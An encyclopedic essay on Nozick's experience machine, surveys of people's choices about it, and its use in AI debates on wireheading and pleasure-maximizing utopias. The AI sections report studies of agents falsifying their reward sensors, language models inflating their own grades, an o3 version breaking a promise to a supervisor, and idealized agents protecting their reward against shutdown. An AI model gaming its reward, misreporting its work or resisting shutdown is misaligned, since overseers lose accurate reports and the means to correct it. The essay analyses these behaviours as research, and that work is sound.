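# Nozick's experience machine and its use in debates on wireheading and AI utopias

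## What is the experience machine, and does it refute hedonism?

The experience machine is a thought experiment about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described it in *The Experience Machine*, a few pages of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a device that could give its user any experiences while the user floated in a tank, and asked readers whether they would plug in. He expected them to refuse. Until about 2010, most philosophers who wrote on the subject thought this refusal refuted hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself. Survey experiments have since made that inference look much less safe. Writers on AI have also used the machine to discuss artificial agents that stimulate their own reward signal and futures in which people have nothing they need to do.

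*Well-being*, which philosophers also call prudential value, is how good or bad a life is for the person who lives it. Something can add to a person's well-being and still be morally bad. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, gives the example of pleasure at another person's misfortune, which may make a life go better for whoever feels it but is still reprehensible. *Hedonism*, here, is the view that well-being depends only on pleasure and pain. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), states it as the claim that if two beings felt the same pleasures and pains, they were equally well off in every respect, taking their lives as wholes.

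Hedonism is one of the *mental-state theories*, which hold that only how experiences feel from the inside adds to well-being. Such theories can count experiences other than pleasure. Kraut (2024), in a Tanner lecture, suggests intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of winning a Nobel Prize. Mental-state theorists can agree that the prize improves the winner's life, but only because of the feelings it causes.

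### Nozick's scenario

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend, or reading an interesting book. While inside, you believe that everything is really happening. If you run short of ideas, you can pick from a large library of other people's experiences. Nozick asked about plugging in "for life", with a break of ten minutes or ten hours every two years to choose the next programme. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an offer of two years, but that is the length of each programme.

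Nozick told readers to ignore the problem of who services the machines, and said that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. He also thought a few moments of distress before plugging in should not count for much against a lifetime of bliss. In his revised version in *The Examined Life* (1989), the choice covers the rest of your life, you will not remember having entered, an optional random device can add uncertainty, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. He set aside whether anyone could build the machine, whether you might already be inside one, whether its contents would make up a real world of their own, and whether it would beat a life of torture. He asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, as it should if all that matters about a life is how it feels from the inside.

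In his 1974 text, Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, we want to do certain things, and the experience of doing them is no substitute. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", and it makes no sense to ask whether he is brave or kind. Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a world that people made, with no contact with any deeper reality. This reason is stranger than the textbook version of the argument suggests, because Nozick had in mind, among others, people who take psychoactive drugs hoping to reach such a reality, while their critics regard the drugs as small experience machines.

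He then imagined further machines to fill the gaps. A *transformation machine* would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, so long as you were still you. If character were all that the tank lacked, you could make yourself brave and witty first and then plug in without losing anything, but he thought that surely nobody would. A *result machine* would produce in the world any result you would have produced, which would satisfy the wish to make a difference. He still found these devices disturbing, because they live our lives for us. He concluded that perhaps we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". *Contact with reality* has become the usual name for what the experience machine's user loses: true beliefs, real acts and real other people.

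In 1989 Nozick imagined everyone in the same tank, each experiencing a coordinated part of one shared illusion, and judged that this "may not be as objectionable, but it is objectionable nevertheless". The philosopher Roger Crisp disagrees in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*. He argues that in a shared virtual world as independent of its inhabitants as ours is of us, people would make choices, keep friends and achieve things, and climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro would take the same planning, skill and nerve as climbing the real one. If he is right, much of what repels people about the solitary tank is the loneliness and the lack of anything to do, and it is hard to see what further harm there is in the mountain being virtual.

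### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

The quick argument against hedonism is that nearly all reasonable people care about reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism is therefore false. Silverstein points out that this confuses two senses of "matters", being cared about and contributing to well-being. I can care whether it rains today, but it doesn't follow that rain affects my well-being. Even when almost everyone wants something for its own sake, that desire can be a poor guide to what is good for them. Suppose tobacco companies lace cigarettes with something so addictive that nearly everybody wants to smoke for the sake of smoking, gets no enjoyment from it, and turns down a cure. It would be odd to conclude that smoking makes their lives go well.

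Nozick did not argue this way, at least by 1989, when he wrote that the connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it". Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, accordingly treats the question "would you plug in?" as a prompt for an intuition, and reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for you, and if hedonism were true it would be. Together they entail that hedonism is false, but only the intuition supports the first premise. Bramble also notes that the philosopher Fred Feldman doubts that the 1974 passage concerns well-being at all, since Nozick discusses only what matters to us and what we would choose. Nozick in fact ends the passage by arguing that we cannot claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them until we know what matters to people besides experience, and that it does not apply to animals too.

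A more careful version treats people's answers as evidence and looks for the best explanation of them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set it out in steps, which in slightly simplified form are these:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better from the inside than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
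3. The best explanation of that preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing is good or bad for people in itself except how pleasure and pain feel.

So, given that it is rational to believe the best explanation, it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

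Philosophers have attacked every one of these steps. Step 1 is a stipulation, and many readers will not grant it. Some worry that the machine will break down. Others argue that it could not provide all the promised pleasures, because simulated companions would lack the subtlety that love and friendship require. Bramble has some sympathy with this argument but concedes that those pleasures would have to be so valuable that no quantity of the others could make up for them. Another suggestion takes the remark about suicide literally. The machine must erase your memory of choosing it, so perhaps you do not survive and somebody else enjoys the bliss. That cannot be the whole explanation for the reluctance to plug in, since being plugged in secretly while asleep, with no such memory to erase, seems no better.

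At step 5, Feldman proposes a form of hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to well-being when the person takes it in something true. This gives the intuitively right answer about the machine, but it also makes the value of a pleasure depend on facts outside the mind, which mental-state theorists deny. In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) cites critics who doubt that the view is still hedonism.

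The objections to step 4 try to explain why we would care about reality even if it did us no good. Silverstein draws on a theory that past happiness shapes our desires. On his account, wanting to keep track of the real world has tended to make people happy, so the desire grew strong and came to feel independent of happiness. Crisp's explanation, as Bramble reports it, is that early humans who prized honesty and accomplishment were harder to deceive and better at hunting, and we have inherited their attitudes through evolution. Bramble asks in reply which intuitions about well-being would withstand this kind of explanation. That seems to me the right question for hedonists to answer, because a liking for pleasure presumably helped our ancestors survive as well.

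### What people choose in surveys

That leaves the claims that nearly everyone prefers reality and that they do so because reality matters to them. Both can be tested, and the main rival explanation for the preference is *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer one's present situation because it is the present one. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) gives everyday examples of this bias. In one, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a free swap, which only about 10% took. Nozick's readers are similarly asked whether they would swap the lives they already have for an alternative.

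The baseline figure comes from Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013, usually cited as 2014). In August 2012, Weijers gave students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, a questionnaire with one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who got Nozick's own scenario, 66 (84%) refused the machine. According to Weijers's count, as reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused rejected some stipulation of the scenario, and 9% said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

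In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked undergraduates to imagine being told that their lives so far had been a program in an experience machine, and then asked whether they wanted to unplug. Each condition had 24 participants and gave different information about their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to return to real life when told nothing about it, 13% when it meant a maximum security prison, and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

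The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the share who would leave the machine, without mentioning the prison, but Weijers identifies it as three students out of 24 in the prison condition. Almost any theory of well-being predicts that people will avoid prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, since a hedonist with no attachment to the present would presumably choose the wealth and sunshine of Monaco. But one student accounts for about four percentage points in samples of this size, the entire difference between Monaco and the condition with no information. De Brigard also did not test Nozick's original scenario on the same groups, so we don't know exactly how much reversing it changed their answers.

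Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also objects that if people prefer the status quo, a scenario in which the machine is the status quo biases answers towards the machine. Weijers had tried to remove the bias with a scenario in which a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now settle in one or the other. When 77 students were asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's version.

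That is a rise of about 40 percentage points, not all of which can be attributed to status quo bias. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points to removing distracting features from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality, which is the only change that addresses the status quo alone.

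Basil Smith raised a different objection to the reversed scenarios in 2011. A person who leaves the machine also leaves everyone they know, and wanting to keep one's family and friends is hardly a bias. Weijers tested the importance of relationships with two online surveys of Americans. In the first, 42% of 140 respondents thought they should accept a cleaned-up version of Nozick's offer. In the second, 101 other respondents read the same offer but were told that all their family and friends had entered machines of their own and were out of reach either way, and 68% thought they should accept. Weijers thinks such figures count against opponents of hedonism, but the second survey could equally support them. Contact with real people is part of what the machine's user is supposed to lose, and the offer became much more attractive when family and friends were already out of reach. The survey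 does weaken the idea that people value reality regardless of who is in it.

People's responses also depend on the kind of device. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of their respondents would accept an experience machine and 53% an experience pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against reading this as a correction of Nozick, because the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it still has real friends and a real job. In 2021, K. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world where every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant, heroin-like pleasure and no virtual world. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should desire to achieve. The question invites a moral judgement about everyone's future, so the answers are weak evidence about what is good for one person.

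Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that trained philosophers were no better than laypeople at following the rules of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople either ignored stipulations or imagined features that the story did not contain.

None of this shows that people give reality no weight. Rowland notes that someone can think contact with reality is good in itself and still think that a great deal of pleasure outweighs it. Such a person would stay in the machine to avoid a life in prison, might well leave it for a life in Monaco, and would send Boris back to his happier life. Hedonism is true only if contact with reality has no value in itself, and a 55% vote for a far more enjoyable life falls well short of establishing that.

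### Two lives that feel the same

If the trouble comes from asking people to give up one life for another, we can instead compare two complete lives, as Crisp (2006) does in *Hedonism Reconsidered*. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The other feels exactly the same from beginning to end, but takes place in an experience machine. A hedonist must call them equally good for the people who live them, and most readers think the real one better. Crisp, who defends hedonism, presents this as the difficulty to overcome. Lin argues that hedonism is false because the real life is higher in well-being and hedonism implies that it is not. Neither person switches lives, so there is no status quo to prefer, and the argument makes no claim about what anyone would choose.

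Rowland tested the idea on 81 people recruited online, using a new version of Boris's story in which both futures would be equally happy. Seventy-three, or 90%, said that Boris should choose the real life. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents could choose only the machine or reality, and a hedonist would want to answer "equally good". Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their choice, that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two options.

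The last point faces what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. Suppose you are 95% sure that only experiences matter, and you are offered two lives that feel identical, only one of which is lived in reality. You should choose the real one every time, because there is a 5% chance that it is better and you give up nothing by choosing it. So 90% of respondents could choose reality while thinking hedonism very probably true. Lin's argument is less vulnerable to this problem, because it concerns which life *is* better, and someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should say that the two are probably equal. Rowland's survey is more vulnerable, because it asked what would be the best thing for Boris to do.

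The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another explanation for the preference, from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They argue that the real novelist and scientist contributes something to the world and the person in the machine does not, so the real life is morally better, and we mistake this for its being better for the person who lives it. This fits Crisp's example well, since it involves important discoveries, but it fits less well if both people lead obscure lives that make no difference to anyone else. Philosophers also disagree about how strong the intuition is. Bramble finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best, but thinks it much more plausible that two lives that feel the same are equal in well-being.

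Weijers and Nicholls propose avoiding the freebie problem by returning to a real trade-off. Respondents would rate two strangers' lives from 1 to 10, one very happy and spent wholly in a machine, the other slightly happy and spent wholly in reality. Unless the vast majority rated the machine life higher, they say, it would be reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. This standard is demanding for hedonists, and the 55% in the Boris survey would not meet it, although Weijers had concluded only that the survey gave no strong evidence either way. Lin thinks the experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out. The surveys are consistent with his view, but not with the old claim that the experience machine is a knockdown refutation.

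In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that people refuse to plug in because of status quo bias, and now also cites risk aversion. He adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This example is closer to Crisp's shared world than to Nozick's tank, because Second Life's users know where they are, meet other real people there, and can log off.

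## Would a reward-maximizing AI plug itself in?

Most people turn down Nozick's machine. Several AI researchers have argued that an artificial agent built to maximize reward would accept the equivalent offer, by taking control of the signal that measures its performance and neglecting its task. They call this *wireheading*, which means stimulating one's own pleasure or reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal is meant to track.

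The term "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, summarize the findings as compulsive self-stimulation in place of natural rewards such as food. Olds and Milner's title calls the effect "positive reinforcement", a behavioural term meaning that the current made the rats press the lever again, whatever it felt like to them.

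*Reinforcement learning* applies the same principle to software. An *agent*, such as a robot controller, a chess program or a language model, takes an action and receives a number called a *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a person, a sensor or another program, and the agent need not feel anything on receiving it.

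Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess agent that gets a reward of 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win. A sufficiently intelligent one will realize that it can alter its sensors to always report 1. *Reward hacking* is a wider term for any exploitation of a badly chosen reward. Africa and Ting mention a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so it appeared to be holding the object. They reserve "wireheading" for interference with the measurement itself, though blocking the camera comes close to that.

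### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what different agents would do with a device for falsifying their own inputs, which they called a *delusion box*. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Every observation passes through it, and the agent can reprogram it at any time. The agents are idealized. Ring and Orseau based them on AIXI, a theoretical agent with no limit on its computing power, which weighs up every computable world that fits its observations and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. What counts as payoff differs from agent to agent:

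- The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward number that arrives as part of each observation.
- The goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached its goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can.

All the agents except the knowledge-seeking one end up relying on the box. The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1, the maximum. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself the shortest series of observations that satisfies its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself.

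The reinforcement-learning agent may use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, the agent gives the box a probability P of being real, and it expects an average reward of r from leaving a real box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values. If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

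Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but point out that the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and receive information from the world, since it has overwritten only one number. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like the person in Nozick's tank, because they have to overwrite what they observe and so lose their view of the world.

Next, Ring and Orseau made the agents mortal by placing each agent's code inside the environment, which could then rewrite it. Once the box reports 1 at every step, the reinforcement-learning agent can't improve its score, and it loses the score only if something changes its code. Its best policy is therefore that of a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original code intact. The argument covers a special case, in which the agent knows its environment fully and the only possible replacement for its code is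 a "simpleton" program that always receives zero. Ring and Orseau think it holds more generally "under reasonable circumstances".

A wireheaded agent may be useless and still be dangerous. Nozick could set aside the question of who services the machines, but the agent can't, because its reward depends on hardware, electricity and people who may want to switch it off for not playing the chess they paid for. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for the goal-seeking agent to reach a state in which it can use the box safely. A reinforcement-learning agent protecting its reward would have the same options.

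How dangerous a reward-maximizing AI is depends on its abilities and on how far ahead it counts reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeking AI as one that wants high reward on the current episode. Such an agent has little reason to prepare for a shutdown next year. A survival agent can also be timid. In one of Ring and Orseau's environments, a certain action temporarily deletes the agent's code, and after a while the agent never tries that action again, even if it has become safe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* nevertheless argues that motives centred on scoring well could lead to human disempowerment, though it concedes that its analysis is speculative.

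### Reward agents and utility agents

If wireheading happens because the agent cares about the evidence of success, an obvious alternative is an agent that cares about success. Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2012. A *utility agent* ranks actions by the states of the world they bring about, and not by the reward it will observe. Everitt and Hutter define the two kinds of agent as follows, where B stands for the agent's own probabilities, *a* for an action, *s* for a resulting state of the world, *r* for an observed reward and *u* for a utility function, which gives each state a score:

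- For a reward agent, the value of *a* is the sum over *s* and *r* of B(*s*|*a*) × B(*r*|*s*) × *r*.
- For a utility agent, the value of *a* is the sum over *s* of B(*s*|*a*) × *u*(*s*).

Suppose the chess agent wins 60% of its games when it plays honestly and loses the rest. Honest play is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 to either agent. But the two agents assign different values to rigging the sensor so that it always reports a win.

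| Action | Value to the reward agent | Value to the utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fix the sensor and play honestly | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fix the sensor and lose | 1 | −1 |

The reward agent gains 0.8 by fixing the sensor, and after that the game makes no difference to it. The utility agent gains nothing from the fix, because *r* does not appear in its sum. Everitt and Hutter link this to Nozick in a footnote, where they write that a reward agent would enter a machine that supplies the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world, while a utility agent would not.

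Giving an agent a utility function over states of the world doesn't by itself prevent wireheading. The sensor is part of the world, and Everitt and Hutter show that an agent will still wirehead if its utility function scores states by what the sensor reports. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a similar weakness, since it checks its goal against its observations. The function has to score the state of the chessboard and ignore the sensor. Such a function is hard to write by hand when the goal is as vague as making humans happy, or when the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't read.

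Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the reward but change its role. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know. This change alone doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can choose its evidence. In their example, the agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that losing is worth +1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. If it sets its reward sensor to always read 1 and then loses on purpose, the reading seems to prove that losing is worth +1. The agent foresees this, so it expects a value of 1 from losing.

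Their remedy is to allow an action only if the reward the agent expects to observe matches the reward its current beliefs about value predict. If the agent fixed its sensor to read 1, it would be certain to observe a 1 after losing, but its beliefs about value give that reward only a one-third chance, so the rule forbids fixing the sensor. Without that option, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral result. Everitt and Hutter compare the rule to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should convince you that there is some, but deciding to look should not, and holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes is cheating.

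They proved that an agent under this restriction has no incentive to wirehead. In a toy simulation with 20 states, the reward agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only states with unfalsified rewards to choose from.

The designers must still supply a starting set of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, and these must agree with the agent's reward forecasts wherever the sensor is accurate. Choosing this set replaces the utility agent's original difficulty of saying what is valuable. Everitt and Hutter sketch how to extract the probabilities from a few states where the sensor is known to be accurate, but leave open which functions to include and what happens when the agreement is only approximate. If the set includes functions that score the sensor's report, wireheading can return. The proof also covers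 only a single action followed by a single reward, and it doesn't exclude accidents. In their example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test.

### How far the comparison with Nozick goes

In Everitt and Hutter's footnote, the reward agent looks like a hedonist, and the two are alike in that each ranks outcomes by something a machine could supply without its usual cause. But a hedonist cares about pleasure because of how it feels. The definition of a reward agent doesn't mention feelings, so a program with no inner life could satisfy it.

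The reward agent also understands its choice, whereas Nozick's user believes she is really writing a novel. The chess agent rigs the sensor because it correctly predicts that it will lose and that the rigged sensor will report a win. Nothing in the definition requires it to forget this afterwards. In this respect it is closer to someone who takes Hindriks and Douven's experience pill and still sees the world as it is.

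The larger difference is that people's refusals to plug in are at least possible evidence about well-being, because nobody decided in advance what those people would care about. A reward agent enters the machine because its designers defined it as maximizing *r*, so its entry is no evidence for hedonism. A utility agent's refusal is likewise no evidence against hedonism, and some utility agents wouldn't refuse. If an agent's utility function ranks states of the world by how much pleasure they contain, it would want everyone capable of pleasure to be plugged in.

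### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

The agents discussed so far maximize reward by definition. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that training a neural network with reward does not by itself produce such an agent. The training algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not be about reward. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes a description of Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector activates near the centre of its visual field. If collecting trash earns reward, training strengthens that pattern, even though the pattern does not refer to reward.

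On this view, a chess model trained on wins may acquire habits that win games without becoming inclined to tamper with its sensor, especially if it never did so during training and so was never rewarded for it. Turner's objection is compatible with the results about idealized agents, but it casts doubt on whether they describe the systems that developers train.

Africa and Ting tested what happens when tampering is easy by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward; in another, it graded itself but an external score set the reward; and in a control condition, it did not grade itself. When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed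 near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

These models did take over the measurement, but Turner would also predict this. High self-grades brought high reward, so training strengthened the habit of giving them, and neither model had to think about reward or want it. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so the inflation looks more like an extra habit than a new goal.

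Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for something closer to a motive. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs. A model that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave alike when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of Python code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whether the model favours the grader or its users.

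They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

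To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. It also gave a larger gap in the grader's favour, 86 percentage points instead of 33, for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack.

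The o3 results are hard to explain if reward only builds habits like grabbing trash. The documents described what graders reward and deliberately left out how AI models behave, so the late version had to apply a new belief about its grader to its own choice. The results are easier to reconcile with Turner's claim that reward training does not *by itself* produce reward-seeking, since the early version had also had some of this training and responded much less. Breaking a promise in order to finish a task is also very different from wireheading, because the model still does the task. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the o3 versions looked for or read the grader itself, which is different from rewriting it, in up to a third of samples.

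One explanation for why reward-seeking grows during training is that the training tasks are varied. Working out what the grader wants helps with almost any task, while a habit of grabbing trash helps only with tasks that involve trash. In a toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it starts out very unlikely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which lets researchers test such explanations quantitatively.

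The effect does not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform, which would fit the variety explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways that one course project can't rule out. Anthropic has reported a trend closer to the one in o3. According to Højmark and colleagues, its model Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished, internally, between environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

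Even a model that clearly seeks reward might not plug itself in. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. The first would have good reason to use a delusion box, but the second would gain nothing from writing its own score unless its overseers were fooled too.

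## Why does Yudkowsky reject happiness as an AI's only goal?

An AI built to maximize pleasure would have good reason to connect everyone to an experience machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued against building such an AI. In the blog post *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take the pills.

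Yudkowsky makes Nozick's point without mentioning him. He accepts that happiness is valuable and asks whether we should also care about the things that make us happy, apart from the happiness they bring. A hedonist has to show more than that happiness is one result of nearly everything we choose. If Yudkowsky takes ibuprofen while writing a post, he values the relief for its own sake, but it may not be his only reason for taking it, or even his main one.

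Yudkowsky thinks full value needs both an objective and a subjective component, such as a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. A pill that produces this joy without the discovery supplies only the subjective component. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts. He thinks this matters in practice if some agents become powerful enough to move people into a perfect simulation and replace their loved ones with mindless copies without their noticing.

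*Value is Fragile* (2009) makes a stronger claim, now known as the *fragility of value*. Yudkowsky argues that human value has several components, some of which could each make the future almost worthless if lost. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind has the feelings people most enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about anything. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things, "having become its own experience machine". He also describes the reverse, an agent that makes real discoveries with no consciousness to enjoy them, but says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

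### What the argument has to assume

Luke Muehlhauser, then a contributor to the group blog LessWrong, explicitly used Nozick in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) to answer people who thought we could make a superintelligent AI safe by programming it to maximize pleasure. He first asks them to imagine a machine that would give them maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life. Its builders would launch them and the machine into deep space at nearly the speed of light, so that nobody could ever interfere. He reports that most people turn down the offer.

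The launch addresses the worry that someone might switch the machine off, but it also takes users away from everyone they know, and Weijers's surveys suggest that this alone deters many people. The machine also offers only pleasure, without the experiences of novels and friendships in Nozick's version. Someone could refuse it because they want more varied experiences and still hold that only experiences matter.

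Muehlhauser accepts that people can misjudge their own desires, so his second step draws on neuroscience. Researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of getting something, from *wanting*, the motivation to pursue it. The two usually occur together but can come apart:

- Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do.
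- Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of liking it when they get it.
- Rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives showed the neural signs of wanting very strong salt, which they had never before found pleasant.

One commenter replied that people only claim to want travel and companionship, and may really want a dopamine hit. If so, a proper experience machine would stimulate wanting as well as liking, and perhaps learning too. The argument does have a gap here, because experiments that separate wanting from pleasure don't show that people want real things in the outside world. But stimulating someone's wanting doesn't give them what they want. The mice with extra dopamine worked harder for sugar, and a person with extra dopamine might long for Costa Rica more intensely while in the machine. The evidence that people want real things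 still comes mainly from Muehlhauser's first step.

Another commenter set out the argument that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky seemed to be attacking: people desire only pleasure for its own sake, and a friendly AI should maximize whatever people desire for its own sake, so it should maximize pleasure. The argument fails if people also want something else for its own sake, even if hedonism is true as a theory of well-being.

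A hedonist can avoid this objection by arguing that only pleasure is good for people and that an AI should maximize what is good for them, regardless of what they want. Silverstein's example of the addictive cigarettes shows that evidence about desires doesn't refute that argument. An opponent must argue either that hedonism is false or that an AI should not simply maximize well-being, perhaps because people are entitled to refuse what is good for them.

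Yudkowsky's 2007 post is mostly about what he values and where he wants to steer the future, so his argument doesn't depend on hedonism being false. It assumes that people want more than pleasure and that an AI's goals should reflect what people want. This makes his position easier to defend than Nozick's. If most people refuse Nozick's machine, that is a good reason not to build an AI that would plug them in anyway, even if hedonism is true. But people's answers change with the wording of the question, so an AI that served their wishes would also need a way to decide which answers to trust.

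### Fun Theory and Nozick's three reasons

In *Fun Theory*, a series of posts from December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky describes what a good future should contain besides pleasure. *31 Laws of Fun* condenses the series into advice for authors and futurists. It tells them to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in utopia for a while, not the moment when that person first hears the good news. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but might not be enjoying himself two months later.

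Two of the posts develop Nozick's first reason, that we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky observes that making a video game easier doesn't always make it better. He would remove drudgery from life to make room for better challenges rather than abolish work altogether. *Living By Your Own Strength* contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and played their own music, with fictional utopias, which tend to offer buttons that do everything. Yudkowsky wants people to use their own brains and bodies, or tools they know how to build, and to grow stronger over time. This also develops Nozick's second reason, that we want to be a certain sort of person, because people in the experience machine don't become more capable.

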